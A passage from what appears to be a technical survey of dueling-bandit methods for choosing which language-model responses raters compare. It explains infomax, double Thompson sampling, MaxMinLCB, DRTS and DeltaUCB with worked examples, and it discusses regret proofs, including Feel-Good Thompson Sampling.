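$$y' = \arg\max_{b \neq y} \operatorname{Var}_z\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid z) - r(x,b \mid z)\big)\Big].$$

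If the first step gives A, which happens two times in three, the rival is D, because the variance for A against D is 0.041, compared with 0.033 for A against B. If the first step gives B, the rival is A. So a response that is probably bad can enter a duel, but only against a response that is best under some particle. C and D can't be compared with each other in this pool, because neither can be the first response.

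Liu and colleagues intend this rule for paid labelling and recommend double TS for serving users. Drawing on Daniel Russo's 2016 work, they argue against using double TS in both situations because Thompson sampling can keep choosing options that are very likely good but not the best, leaving other promising options unexplored. They add that double TS tends to select two responses of similar quality, and such pairs produce only small corrections to the language model when the duels also train it.

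### MaxMinLCB

Some rules replace the particles with an interval for each response. If $\mu_j$ is the mean reward of response $j$ across the particles and $s_j$ is the standard deviation, the lower and upper bounds are

$$L_j = \mu_j - \beta s_j, \qquad U_j = \mu_j + \beta s_j.$$

The multiplier $\beta$ scales the width of the intervals. With $\beta = 1$, the intervals are 1.54 to 2.12 for A, 1.00 to 2.00 for B, exactly 0 for C, and −3.00 to 1.00 for D.

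Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, in *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (2024), introduced MaxMinLCB, where LCB stands for "lower confidence bound". They describe the choice of a pair as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower replies. In the form that Melikidze and colleagues use with language models, the steps are:

1. Sample N responses and compute the bounds.
2. For each response, find the lowest probability of winning that it could have against any rival, using its own lower bound and the rival's upper bound.
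3. Take the response for which this worst case is least bad.
4. Compare it with the rival that produced the worst case.

As formulas,

$$j_1 = \arg\max_{j}\min_{j' \neq j}\sigma(L_j - U_{j'}), \qquad j_2 = \arg\min_{j \neq j_1}\sigma(L_{j_1} - U_j).$$

A's worst case is a 39% chance of beating B. The worst cases for B, C and D are all against A, with chances of 25%, 11% and 0.6%. A has the highest worst-case chance, so the rule picks A and compares it with B.

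Once A is in the pair, its lower bound is the same in every comparison, so the rival is the other response with the highest upper bound. The pair consists of a response that is safely good and the one that could most plausibly beat it. The abstract of *Bandits with Preference Feedback* describes this as balancing exploration and exploitation within the pair as well as over successive rounds. The rule is meant to keep regret low.

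The choice of pair can depend on $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, D's upper bound rises to 3.00 and B's only to 2.50, so MaxMinLCB compares A with D. Melikidze and colleagues tried both 1 and 2 and chose whichever gave better results after training. For MaxMinLCB, they used 1 when the duels were meant to train a language model and 2 when they were meant to train a reward model.

### Pairs with a large difference in quality

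Melikidze and colleagues propose two more rules for a different purpose, which is to collect preferred and rejected responses that a language model can learn from directly. Both rules rely on the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. According to this hypothesis, the difference in quality between two responses matters more for this kind of training than how good either one is. A clear difference also makes the rater's choice less noisy.

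Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) replaces one of the two searches for a good response with a search for a bad one:

1. Sample N responses.
2. Draw a plausible reward function and take the response with the highest reward under it.
3. Draw another and take the response with the lowest reward under it.
4. Repeat step 3 if the two responses are the same, with a random choice after too many failures.

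With particles as the reward functions,

$$y = \arg\max_{n} r(x,y_n \mid z), \qquad y' = \arg\min_{n} r(x,y_n \mid z').$$

D is the worst response under particles 1 and 3, and C is the worst under particle 2. DRTS therefore compares A with D 44% of the time, A with C 22%, B with D 22%, and B with C 11%, and it never compares A with B.

DeltaUCB, whose last three letters stand for "upper confidence bound", makes a similar choice without any random draws:

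1. Sample N responses and compute the bounds.
2. For each ordered pair, compute the highest plausible probability that the first response would win.
3. Compare the pair for which this probability is highest.

It selects

$$\arg\max_{j \neq j'}\sigma(U_j - L_{j'}).$$

With $\beta = 1$, the rule picks A and D, whose largest plausible gap is 5.12, compared with 5.00 for B and D. With $\beta = 2$, it picks B and D, whose gap is 7.50, compared with 7.41 for A and D, because B's reward is more uncertain than A's. Uncertainty also helps to explain why the rule selects D. A response known to have a reward of exactly −2.5 would be worse on average than D, but with $\beta = 1$ the rule would still choose D, because D's lower bound is −3.0. DeltaUCB therefore explores, although the duels it picks are always expected to be lopsided.

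When one response is clearly better than the other, comparing them does little to improve a reward model, but the pair can still show a language model what to write and what to avoid. If the language model is trained only on pairs that a rater has compared, the same pairs have to serve both purposes. Asghari and colleagues partly separate the two. They send the rater the infomax pair and use the answer to update the reward model. They then train the language model on that pair and on the responses from the same pool with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, which no rater has to compare.

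The data that Melikidze and colleagues collected suggests that the rules behave as their formulas imply. Each of their pools contained one response from each of 30 language models, the smallest with half a billion parameters and the largest with 671 billion. A judge model scored responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average won the duel. The average scores were:

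| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double TS | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 |

Double TS and MaxMinLCB chose two excellent responses whose scores differed by less than 0.3. DRTS and DeltaUCB chose pairs in which the preferred response was nearly as good but the rejected one was far worse. The preferred responses in infomax's pairs were barely better than the rejected responses in random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues found that infomax mostly selected small, older models. They suggest that this is because large recent models get near-perfect scores so consistently that the learner has little uncertainty about them, while small models often fail but sometimes write a good response. Responses from a single language model would probably differ less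 in quality.

### A response that only one particle ranks first

Now suppose that D's reward under particle 2 is 3.0 instead of 1.0. D is then the best response under that particle and still the worst under the other two. Its mean rises only to −0.33, below C's. The rules select these pairs before and after the change, with $\beta = 1$ where a rule uses bounds:

| Rule | D at 1.0 under particle 2 | D at 3.0 under particle 2 | Goal |
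|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Any pair, 17% each | Any pair, 17% each | Typical responses, no reward model needed |
| Boltzmann, temperature 0.5 | A–B (94%) | A–B (92%) | High predicted quality |
| Infomax | C–D | C–D | Best-response identification |
| Double TS | A–B | A–D | Low regret |
| Most uncertain rival | A–D (67%), A–B (33%) | A–D (67%), C–D (33%) | Best-response identification |
| MaxMinLCB | A–B | A–D | Low regret |
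| DRTS | A–D (44%), A–C (22%), B–D (22%), B–C (11%) | A–D (44%), C–D (33%), A–C (22%) | Contrasting training examples |
| DeltaUCB | A–D | A–D | Contrasting training examples |

Double TS now compares A with D every time, since these are the only responses that any particle ranks first. Boltzmann exploration on the mean scores draws D as the first response only 0.8% of the time, and fewer than 3% of its duels include D. Raising the temperature would include D more often, but C would still be more likely than D at every temperature because its mean is higher. A single score per response doesn't capture the fact that D has one chance in three of being the best response, while C isn't the best under any particle.

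D will probably lose, so double TS incurs some regret on this prompt by selecting it, but the comparison tests whether particle 2 is right. If D loses repeatedly, training lowers the reward that particle 2 assigns to it, and the rule stops selecting it.

Infomax still selects C and D, whose variance of 0.223 is slightly higher than the 0.209 for A and D. The most-uncertain-rival rule selects the same pair when it draws particle 2. It starts with D as a possible winner, then picks C because their duel would be the most uncertain.

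### Different calculations under the same name

Papers use the names "infomax" and "double TS" for calculations that can select different pairs, which matters when comparing their results.

Liu and colleagues test a pure-exploration rule that chooses the pair of responses whose reward gap has the highest variance, without converting the gap to a probability. In the original example, this rule picks A and D (variance 5.1) over C and D (4.0). The variance counts the full difference between a gap of 3 and a gap of 5, although a rater's choice would be almost the same for both.

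Melikidze and colleagues measure uncertainty by the width of an interval for the preference probability, from $\sigma(L_j - U_{j'})$ to $\sigma(U_j - L_{j'})$. This version also picks C and D, but it may treat a pair as uncertain even when every particle makes the same prediction. Suppose the pool contains two responses written as dialogues, the unfamiliar format from the earlier example, which is worth −0.8, 0.1 or 0.9 depending on the particle. Only one of them answers the question in its first sentence, which is worth 1.2 under every particle. The format's value cancels, so all three particles predict a 77% chance that the direct answer wins, and the variance of that prediction is zero. The interval version calculates each response's bounds separately, so the uncertainty about the format widens both sets of bounds, and the interval runs from 38% to 95%.

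The same problem affects their double TS and DRTS. Both draw a separate score for each response, uniformly between its lower and upper bounds, instead of drawing a particle. A particle scores the whole pool consistently, so one that favors dialogues raises the scores of both dialogues. Separate draws may give one dialogue a high score and the other a low score, even though they share the same unfamiliar format.

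Separate draws also change how often an uncertain response gets the highest score. When D's reward under particle 2 is 3.0, D is the best response in one third of the particles, but with $\beta = 1$ it gets the highest score in only 14% of separate draws. In the original example, separate draws raise the chance of drawing A from 67% to 82%. A test of one version of double TS is therefore only indirect evidence about the other.

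### Computing cost

Passive exploration needs only two responses per duel, while the rules that Dwaracherla and colleagues compared it with needed a pool of 100. Most of the extra computation goes into generating and embedding these responses.

The calculations that follow are small in comparison. For 100 responses and ten particles, every ensemble rule needs 1,000 rewards. Double TS then only has to find the highest reward under each particle it draws. The most-uncertain-rival rule also computes 990 probabilities, one for each particle and each of the 99 possible rivals. Infomax computes 49,500, one for each particle and each of the 4,950 pairs. Dwaracherla and colleagues used 30 random draws from their ten particles, so they computed about three times as many. The number of pairs grows with the square of the pool size. Asghari and colleagues used sixteen responses, which form 120 pairs,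 so they needed only 12,000 probabilities with 100 particles.

MaxMinLCB and DeltaUCB don't need to check every pair. The logistic function always rises with the gap, so DeltaUCB can find the highest upper bound and the lowest lower bound, then check the next candidates if both belong to the same response. MaxMinLCB has a similar shortcut, because each response's worst-case rival is the other response with the highest upper bound.

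Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating the responses for their main collection of prompts took 600 GPU hours, while selecting pairs and updating the reward model took 32. Scoring the responses with the judge took another 600, but only because they scored every response in advance to test many rules. In normal use, the judge would score only two responses per prompt.

Careful selection reduces the raters' work but requires the language model to write more responses. This is more worthwhile when an expert has to read each pair than when the rater is a cheap model. Writing more responses can also make a user wait longer for the two being compared, although the language model can write them all in parallel.

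## Regret proofs for a fixed set of options: the original Double Thompson Sampling

*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) introduced Double TS for repeated comparisons among a short list of options. Its main test case was web search, where the options were rankers, or formulas for ordering search results, and each duel showed which of two rankers a user preferred. The algorithm records only how often each of the K options has beaten each of the others, and it uses no prompt or reward model.

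### Which option counts as best

Wu and Liu assume that each option has a fixed probability of beating each other option. These probabilities don't have to come from rewards, so cycles are possible, and then it isn't obvious which option is best. The table shows five rankers from a Microsoft search data set, with the percentage of duels that the ranker in the row wins against the ranker in the column:

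| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Rankers beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 48.4 | 51.9 | 52.9 | 51.8 | 3 |
| 2 | 51.6 | – | 48.1 | 53.0 | 53.9 | 3 |
| 3 | 48.1 | 51.9 | – | 50.4 | 51.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 47.1 | 47.0 | 49.6 | – | 50.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 48.8 | 49.7 | – | 0 |

A Condorcet winner beats every other option, meaning it wins more than half of its duels against each. These rankers have no Condorcet winner, because 1 loses to 2, 2 loses to 3, and 3 loses to 1. A Copeland winner is an option that beats the largest number of others. Rankers 1, 2 and 3 are all Copeland winners, since each beats three others. Without ranker 2, ranker 1 would be the Condorcet winner. When rewards follow the Bradley–Terry model, the option with the highest reward is always the Condorcet winner.

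Wu and Liu define regret using the share of opponents that each option beats, which is 3/4 for each of the first three rankers, 1/4 for ranker 4 and 0 for ranker 5. The regret of a duel is the highest share of any option minus the average share of the two options in the duel. Comparing rankers 1 and 4 gives a regret of 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Comparing ranker 1 with ranker 2, or with itself, gives zero regret. The shares don't depend on margins, so ranker 3's share would be the same if it won 99% of its duels with ranker 4 instead of 50.4%.

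### One round of the algorithm

The learner keeps a table in which $B_{ij}$ is the number of times that option $i$ has beaten option $j$. In round $t$ it computes an upper and a lower confidence bound on the probability that $i$ beats $j$:

$$u_{ij},\, l_{ij} = \frac{B_{ij}}{B_{ij}+B_{ji}} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \log t}{B_{ij}+B_{ji}}}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the width of the interval, and Wu and Liu used 0.51. The round then has four steps:

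1. For each option, count the opponents that it might still beat, which are those for which its upper bound is above 1/2. Keep only the options with the highest count.
2. For every pair, draw a preference probability from the distribution Beta($B_{ij}+1$, $B_{ji}+1$). The first pick is the remaining option that beats the most opponents according to these draws, with ties broken at random.
3. For every other option, draw a new probability that it beats the first pick. Ignore any option whose lower bound against the first pick is above 1/2. The second pick is the option with the highest draw, and the first pick itself takes part with a fixed value of 1/2.
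4. Run the duel and add the result to the table.

A Beta distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1. Each pair starts at Beta(1, 1), which makes all of these numbers equally likely. Each win adds 1 to the first parameter, and each loss adds 1 to the second. If A has 6 wins and 2 losses against B, the distribution for the probability that A beats B is Beta(7, 3), which has a mean of 0.7 and gives a 91% chance that A is the better of the two.

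Suppose also that A leads C by 4 wins to 3, and B leads C by 4 wins to 2. After only 21 duels, the intervals are wide. B has won a quarter of its duels with A, but its upper bound is 0.69, so all three options survive the first step. Say the draws are 0.66 for A beating B, 0.58 for A beating C, and 0.45 for B beating C. A beats two opponents in these draws, C beats one, and B beats none, so A is the first pick. New draws then give B a 0.35 chance of beating A, and C a 0.55 chance. C's number is the highest, so the learner compares A with C.

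If C's second draw had been 0.44, A's fixed value of 0.5 would have been the highest, and the algorithm would have compared A with itself. With this table, A is compared with itself in 58% of the rounds in which it is the first pick. The algorithm needs such rounds to keep its regret low once it has found the winner.

With ten times as many duels and the same proportions, B's upper bound against A falls to 0.43. B can then beat at most one opponent while A and C might each beat two, so B can no longer be the first pick, though it can still be the second.

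Wu and Liu also tested a version without either bound, which they call "pure D-TS", and it failed in two ways. In one artificial data set, option 1 beats each of four others 55% of the time, while option 2 loses to option 1 but beats the remaining three 95% of the time. Option 2 wins more comparisons in the random draws, so the pure version often chooses it first. The upper bound removes option 2 once it has lost to option 1 enough times. The second failure occurs when a Copeland winner loses to some option that isn't a winner. That option nearly always gets the highest draw in step 3, so the algorithm keeps comparing the winner with that option instead of with itself, and regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The lower bound removes the opponent once it is clear that it beats the winner. A Condorcet winner loses to no other option, so the algorithm doesn't need the lower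 bound when there is one.

### Where the regret bounds come from

Wu and Liu proved that if no pair is exactly tied, the expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order $K^2 \log T$. They describe this as the first regret bound for Thompson sampling in dueling bandits. The bound grows slowly with $T$, since going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles $\log T$.

No round can cost more than 1, so a limit on the number of duels that include a non-winner is also a limit on regret. The proof fixes the first pick and counts how often each possible second pick joins it:

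- **A weaker opponent** joins only when its draw is above 1/2. As the pair's record grows, the Beta distribution narrows and such draws become rare. About $\log T$ duels, multiplied by a constant that depends on the pair, make them rare enough.
- **A stronger opponent** joins until its lower bound passes 1/2. This takes at most about $4\alpha \log T/\Delta^2$ duels, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the pair's preference probability and 1/2.
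- **The first pick itself**, if it isn't a winner, joins only when all the stronger opponents still allowed have unluckily low draws. The expected number of these rounds doesn't grow with $T$.

There are roughly $K^2$ combinations of a first and a second pick, and each can take on the order of $\log T$ rounds, which gives the product $K^2 \log T$. The constants can be large. Over a million rounds, the limit is about 2,800 duels for a stronger opponent that wins 60% of the time, and about 280,000 for one that wins 51%.

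A second proof lowers the bound to order $K \log T + K^2 \log\log T$ when there is a Condorcet winner, and in many cases without one. It also assumes that certain ties do not occur. Wu and Liu call the method back substitution. When a non-winner is the first pick, choosing its opponent is like an ordinary bandit problem in which each opponent's payoff is its chance of winning. A good bandit algorithm that runs for $n$ rounds chooses each inferior option only about $\log n$ times. The first proof showed that a non-winner is the first pick in at most about $K \log T$ rounds. Substituting this number for $n$ gives $\log(K \log T)$, which grows like $\log\log T$.

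Only duels in which the winner is the first pick, and duels between a non-winner and its strongest opponent, can still take $\log T$ rounds per pair. There are about $K$ pairs of each kind, which explains the $K \log T$ term. The other pairs, about $K^2$ in total, contribute $\log\log T$ each.

The improvement is mostly theoretical. With 100 options and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, $K \log T$ is about 1,400 and $K^2 \log\log T$ is about 26,000. The first term would exceed the second only after about $10^{281}$ rounds. The full bound also includes a term of order $K^3$, which doesn't grow with time but is a million for 100 options.

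The algorithm probably does better than its bound. An older algorithm, Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), has a smaller upper bound on regret, of order $K^2 + K \log T$, but higher regret in experiments, so Li, Markov and colleagues (2018, *MergeDTS*) suspect that the analysis of double TS is loose. Wu and Liu thought so too, since the proof relies heavily on confidence bounds that seldom removed any options in their experiments. Other algorithms have since avoided the $K^2$ term. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) finds a likely Condorcet winner through knockout tournaments and then compares it with itself, which gives regret of order $K \log T$. The constant depends on the closest pair among all the options, so two nearly tied losers can make the method slow.

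### Experiments with known preference tables

Wu and Liu compared double TS with nine other algorithms in simulations, drawing the result of each duel from a table of preference probabilities like the one above. Some tables came from real data on six rankers from a search engine for scientific papers, 16 kinds of sushi, and the Microsoft rankers in groups of 5, 16 and 32. Others were artificial, including one with 500 options. They averaged results over 500 runs for the small problems, but over only 10 for the largest.

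When a Condorcet winner existed, double TS had the lowest regret on every table except the artificial one with the 95% favourite. There, SAVAGE, which explores first and then commits to one option, did best. Double TS also beat RMED1, which is provably optimal in the long run under a slightly different definition of regret. Wu and Liu attribute this to the early rounds. RMED1 relies on its current estimates and can keep choosing poor options for a long time after some misleading results, whereas random draws always give the best option some chance.

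Without a Condorcet winner, the results were more mixed. Double TS breaks ties at random, so it keeps switching among several Copeland winners, which increases its regret. A variant called D-TS⁺ breaks ties by estimated regret instead. On the five rankers in the table, its regret was less than 10% of that of CCB, an algorithm based on confidence bounds. D-TS⁺ also beat ECW-RMED, the strongest competitor, and its regret varied far less, with a standard deviation of 13% of the mean against almost 200% for ECW-RMED. On an artificial table with several equally good winners, ECW-RMED did better than both versions of double TS, but this advantage disappeared when feedback arrived in batches of more than about 300 rounds. Double TS's robustness to delay is useful with language models, where raters' answers usually come in batches.

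Later work supports the low regret of double TS. Li and colleagues called it the state of the art for small problems but unsuitable for large ones because it requires too much computation. It draws a sample for every pair in each round, so the computation per round grows with $K^2$.

The other reservation is that double TS achieves low regret at the expense of information about how the options differ. Saxena, Chen and Liu (2021), in *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits*, simulated educational experiments with three or five teaching conditions, running each setting 5,000 times. Double TS had lower regret than random pairing and gave almost every student the best condition. But random pairing needed fewer participants to detect the differences between conditions, and when all conditions were equally good, double TS led to more false detections of a difference. Their test covered every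 pair of conditions, which is more than is needed to find the best one.

### What changed with language models

The version that Dwaracherla and colleagues used for responses keeps the two random draws but changes most of what surrounds them:

| | Original | Language-model version |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The same K in every round | A new pool for every prompt |
| Record of past duels | Table of wins for every pair | Reward model trained on all duels |
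| Random draw | A probability for each pair | A reward function for the whole pool |
| Removal of unlikely winners | Upper and lower confidence bounds | None |
| Same option picked twice | Allowed | Redraw until the picks differ |

The table of wins had to be dropped because every pair in a new pool would start at Beta(1, 1), so the original algorithm would choose two responses at random, however many duels it had already seen. The original remains useful when the options stay the same. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, used it to choose among instructions for a language model, starting with 50 and testing them on many questions. A judge model compared the answers. On four question-answering tasks, double TS found better instructions sooner than RUCB or random pairing did.

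Dropping the confidence bounds is less risky than the failures of pure D-TS suggest, because those failures require preferences that no reward function can produce. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if option A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, A must beat C about 96% of the time. A sampled reward function also ranks the whole pool without cycles, so the algorithm doesn't need to count each option's victories. If raters' real preferences are cyclic, though, there are no longer confidence bounds to limit the damage.

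### Which parts of the proof no longer apply

The original proof counts how often each pair of options is compared, but if the learner uses each pool of responses only once, any two responses are compared at most once. Treating every response as a separate option doesn't give a useful bound. With 10,000 prompts and 100 responses to each, the number of options $K$ would be a million and $K^2 \log T$ would be about nine trillion, although regret over 10,000 rounds can't exceed 10,000.

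The individual steps of the proof also fail for the new version. The limit on duels with weaker opponents depends on a Beta distribution that narrows at a known rate as a pair's record grows, but the spread of an ensemble of neural networks is not guaranteed to narrow this way. The limit for stronger opponents comes from the lower confidence bound, which the new version lacks. Back substitution requires the draws for a pair to change only when that pair meets, but training on any duel can change the reward of every response. It also requires the two sets of draws to be independent, but the new version redraws until the picks differ, which makes the second set depend on the first.

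Logarithmic regret is also impossible when there is a single winner and the learner must show two different responses, because every round then adds to its average regret. Suppose five options have a strict order, so that the best beats all the others and the runner-up beats three of the other four. Showing these two, the best pair available, adds 0.125 to the regret each round, or 125,000 over a million rounds. Saxena and colleagues imposed the same requirement because an experimenter is unlikely to show someone two identical options.

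Weak regret avoids this problem, because a learner can keep the winner in every duel and vary its opponent without adding regret. Wang and Ding proved that, for a fixed set of options with a Condorcet winner and no ties, the total weak regret of an algorithm of this kind stays bounded however long it runs.

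## Regret proofs when every prompt brings new responses

The original Double Thompson Sampling learns almost nothing useful when each round brings new options. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) reports a simulation of the algorithm with 50 options, each described by ten numbers that were redrawn every round. Over 100 runs, its average regret was nearly the same as that of random pairing. The algorithm counted wins by option number, but option 7 was a different item in each round, so its past wins didn't help predict the result of its next duel.

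### A shared reward function over features

The remedy is to learn about features that all options share. Most proofs start from a linear model, in which a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, describes each prompt and response, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r^*(x,y) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(x,y)\rangle .$$

The learner can compute the features but doesn't know the weights $\theta^*$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the outcome of a duel depends only on the difference between the two responses' feature lists, $z = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')$. The learner records the differences covered by past duels in a matrix, $V = \lambda I + \sum z z^\top$, where the sum runs over those duels and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Its uncertainty about the reward gap in a new duel with difference $z$ is proportional to $\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}$.

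Suppose responses have two features, whether they answer directly and whether they are dialogues. The learner has seen 100 duels between responses that differed only in directness and four between responses that differed only in format. Ignoring $\lambda$, the uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ for a new pair that differs only in directness and $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ for one that differs only in format, even if neither response has appeared before. The uncertainty is zero for two direct dialogues because their features are identical and cancel.

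In this setting, regret bounds depend more on the number of features than on the number of options. The standard bounds on cumulative regret are of order $d\sqrt{T}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $T$ is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ten features and 10,000 rounds give a bound of 1,000, or 0.1 per round.

### MaxInP and CoLSTIM

The first algorithms for this model relied on upper confidence bounds. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) introduced MaxInP, short for Maximum-Informative-Pair:

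1. Compare random pairs for an initial period.
2. Estimate the weights that best explain all duels so far.
3. In each new pool, keep only the responses that could plausibly be the best.
4. Of these, compare the two whose reward gap is most uncertain.

A later variant, MaxPairUCB, skips the third step. According to *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026), it selects the pair with the highest total of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the gap.

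CoLSTIM, from Bengs and colleagues, adds random noise to each response's estimated reward, with more noise where the estimate is less certain. The response with the highest result becomes the first of the pair. The second is the response with the highest total of estimated reward and a bonus for uncertainty about the gap between it and the first. In their simulation, CoLSTIM had the lowest regret, while MaxInP did only slightly better than random pairing and took over 20 times as long to choose its pairs. However, Bengs and colleagues had to choose MaxInP's settings because none were reported for its original experiments.

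Both algorithms have regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. Weak regret, which counts only the better response in each duel, isn't much smaller in the worst case. For a fixed set of options, total weak regret can stay bounded as $T$ grows, but Bengs and colleagues proved that in the linear model every algorithm has weak regret of order at least $\sqrt{dT}$ on some problem. Their worst-case result allows the gaps between responses to shrink as $T$ grows, while the bounded result treats the gaps as fixed.

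### Feel-Good Thompson Sampling

Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, gave the first regret proof for Thompson sampling in this linear setting. Their algorithm, FGTS.CDB, is close to Double TS:

1. A prompt and its pool arrive.
2. Draw two weight vectors, $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$, independently.
3. Pick the best response under $\theta^1$ and the best response under $\theta^2$.
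4. Run the duel and add the result to the data.

If both draws favour the same response, the algorithm compares it with itself.

The two vectors come from slightly different distributions. For draw $j$, the probability of a weight vector $\theta$ is proportional to

$$p_0(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_{i}\Big[\eta \log\big(1+e^{-o_i\langle\theta,\,\phi_i^1-\phi_i^2\rangle}\big) - \mu \max_{a}\big\langle\theta,\,\phi(x_i,a)-\phi_i^{3-j}\big\rangle\Big]\Big).$$

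$p_0$ is the prior, the sum covers all past rounds, and $o_i$ is 1 if the first pick won and −1 if it lost. $\phi_i^1$ and $\phi_i^2$ are the feature vectors of the two picks. The first term in the brackets is the usual loss of a reward model, so with $\mu = 0$ and $\eta = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary posterior.

The second term is the "feel-good" bonus. It favours weight vectors under which the best response in each past pool would have beaten the *other* draw's pick by a wide margin. Zhang (2022) introduced a bonus of this kind for ordinary bandits, after showing that plain Thompson sampling can have needlessly high regret in the worst case. The danger is that the posterior may undervalue a good kind of response. Few draws then select it, and the learner rarely collects the duels that would correct the error.

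The bonus is small. For 2,500 rounds and rewards between −1 and 1, the proof sets $\mu$ to about 0.0007. Suppose two weight vectors fit the duels equally well, but one predicts a margin 1.0 larger in each of 1,000 past rounds. The bonus makes the vector with the larger margins about twice as likely as the other.

### Why the two picks must be independent

The proof splits the regret of each pick into two parts. For the first pick $y^1$, with $y^2$ the other pick and $y^*$ the best response in the pool,

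$$r^*(y^*) - r^*(y^1) = \underbrace{\big[\text{predicted lead of } y^1 \text{ over } y^2 - \text{true lead}\big]}_{\text{error on the duel}} - \underbrace{\big[\text{predicted lead of } y^1 \text{ over } y^2 - \text{true lead of } y^* \text{ over } y^2\big]}_{\text{optimism}},$$

where the predictions come from $\theta^1$. For example, let the true rewards be 2.0 for the best response, 1.5 for the first pick and 1.0 for the second, and let $\theta^1$ predict that the first pick leads the second by 1.2. The error is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and the optimism is 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2. The difference is 0.5, which is exactly the first pick's regret. Regret is therefore low if the learner predicts the gap in its own duels accurately and isn't too pessimistic about the best response. Duels reduce the error, and the bonus limits the pessimism.

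The optimism part of the proof needs $\theta^1$ to behave like a fresh draw even when the other pick is given. It does as long as $\theta^1$ and the second pick are independent given the past duels. Redrawing until the picks differ, as the language-model version of Double TS does, breaks this independence. For example, if only A and B can ever score highest and one pick is B, the other must be A. Choosing the most uncertain rival also breaks it, since the rival depends on the first pick.

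The error part is harder, because $\theta^1$ determines both the prediction and the response it is about. Li and colleagues show that with $d$ features the expected error in one round is at most

$$d\lambda + \frac{1}{4\lambda}\,\big(\text{average squared error of a fresh draw on the same duel}\big)$$

for any positive $\lambda$ (a new quantity, unrelated to the one in $V$). The squared errors add up to roughly $d$ over all rounds, because the draws have to fit a growing number of duels. With $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{T}$, both terms then total about $d\sqrt{T}$.

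The paper also proves a matching lower bound. For any algorithm, some weight vector makes the expected regret at least of order $d\sqrt{T}$, so no method can improve on this rate in general. But the bound assumes that each pool contains every feature vector of length up to 1, which is far more choice than 100 sampled responses offer. For a pool of $K$ options, more elaborate versions of MaxInP and CoLSTIM have regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}$, which is about a tenth of $d\sqrt{T}$ with 512 features and 100 responses. Bengs and colleagues left these versions out of their experiments because such methods tend to do poorly in practice.

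The upper bound describes how regret grows but gives little indication of its actual size. For $d$ features, $T$ rounds and rewards between $-B$ and $B$, the bound is $10e^B d\sqrt{T}$ times a logarithmic factor. With $B = 1$, ten features and 2,500 rounds, the bound is over 13,000 even without the logarithmic factor, while a learner that chose the worst response every time would have a regret of at most 5,000.

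### Sampling and simulations

The distribution of weight vectors has no simple formula to draw from, so Li and colleagues use Langevin sampling. Starting from some weight vector, the learner repeatedly takes a small step that reduces the total loss and adds random noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \delta\,\nabla\big[\text{total loss} - \log p_0(\theta)\big] + \sqrt{2\delta}\,\xi .$$

Here $\delta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is a vector of standard normal noise. The noise keeps the vector being updated from settling at the single best fit. After many small steps, that vector has visited each region roughly in proportion to the region's probability under the distribution.

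FGTS.CDB was tested in a simulation where the learner chose among 32 options for 2,500 rounds, with 5, 10 or 15 features that were each 1 or −1. It had much lower regret than MaxInP, MaxPairUCB and CoLSTIM in all three settings, and its results varied least between runs. Each competitor used the best of four settings for its exploration strength, which made the comparison fairer. With five features, only 32 different options are possible, so that setting hardly tests learning about new ones.

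In simulation, Li and colleagues were surprised to find that their algorithm still performed well without the bonus ($\mu = 0$). This version draws twice from one ordinary posterior and compares the two winners, which is Double TS without redrawing. Their theorem covers only the version with the bonus. They suggest that the randomness of the draws may provide enough exploration without it, but leave a proof to future work.

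It is also unclear how closely the simulated draws followed the intended distribution. The step size started at 0.005 and shrank by 1% after each round. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it was below a ten-thousandth of its initial value after 1,000 rounds, and later draws would have barely moved.

### Replacing the linear reward with a network

A weighted sum can't represent every reward. If raters prefer medium-length answers, no single weight on length is right. Verma and colleagues replace the sum with a neural network $h(x,y;\theta)$ and measure uncertainty almost as in the linear case. As features, they use the network's gradient, which lists how much the score would change if each weight moved slightly. If two responses have nearly the same gradient, any small change to the network moves their scores together, so there is little uncertainty about the difference between their scores.

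Both algorithms first pick the response with the highest score. To choose its opponent, NDB-UCB adds an uncertainty bonus to each response's score and picks the response with the highest total. NDB-TS instead draws a random reward gap for each response, centred on the network's prediction, and picks the response with the largest gap. It therefore uses Thompson sampling for only the second pick.

The regret bound has the form $\tilde d\sqrt{T}$, where the effective dimension $\tilde d$ measures how many directions the gradients vary in substantially. Average regret approaches zero only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. The proof also requires a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights. The approximation error scales as $t^{4/3}m^{-1/6}$ after $t$ rounds with a network of width $m$, so keeping it constant when the number of rounds doubles requires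 a network about 256 times as wide.

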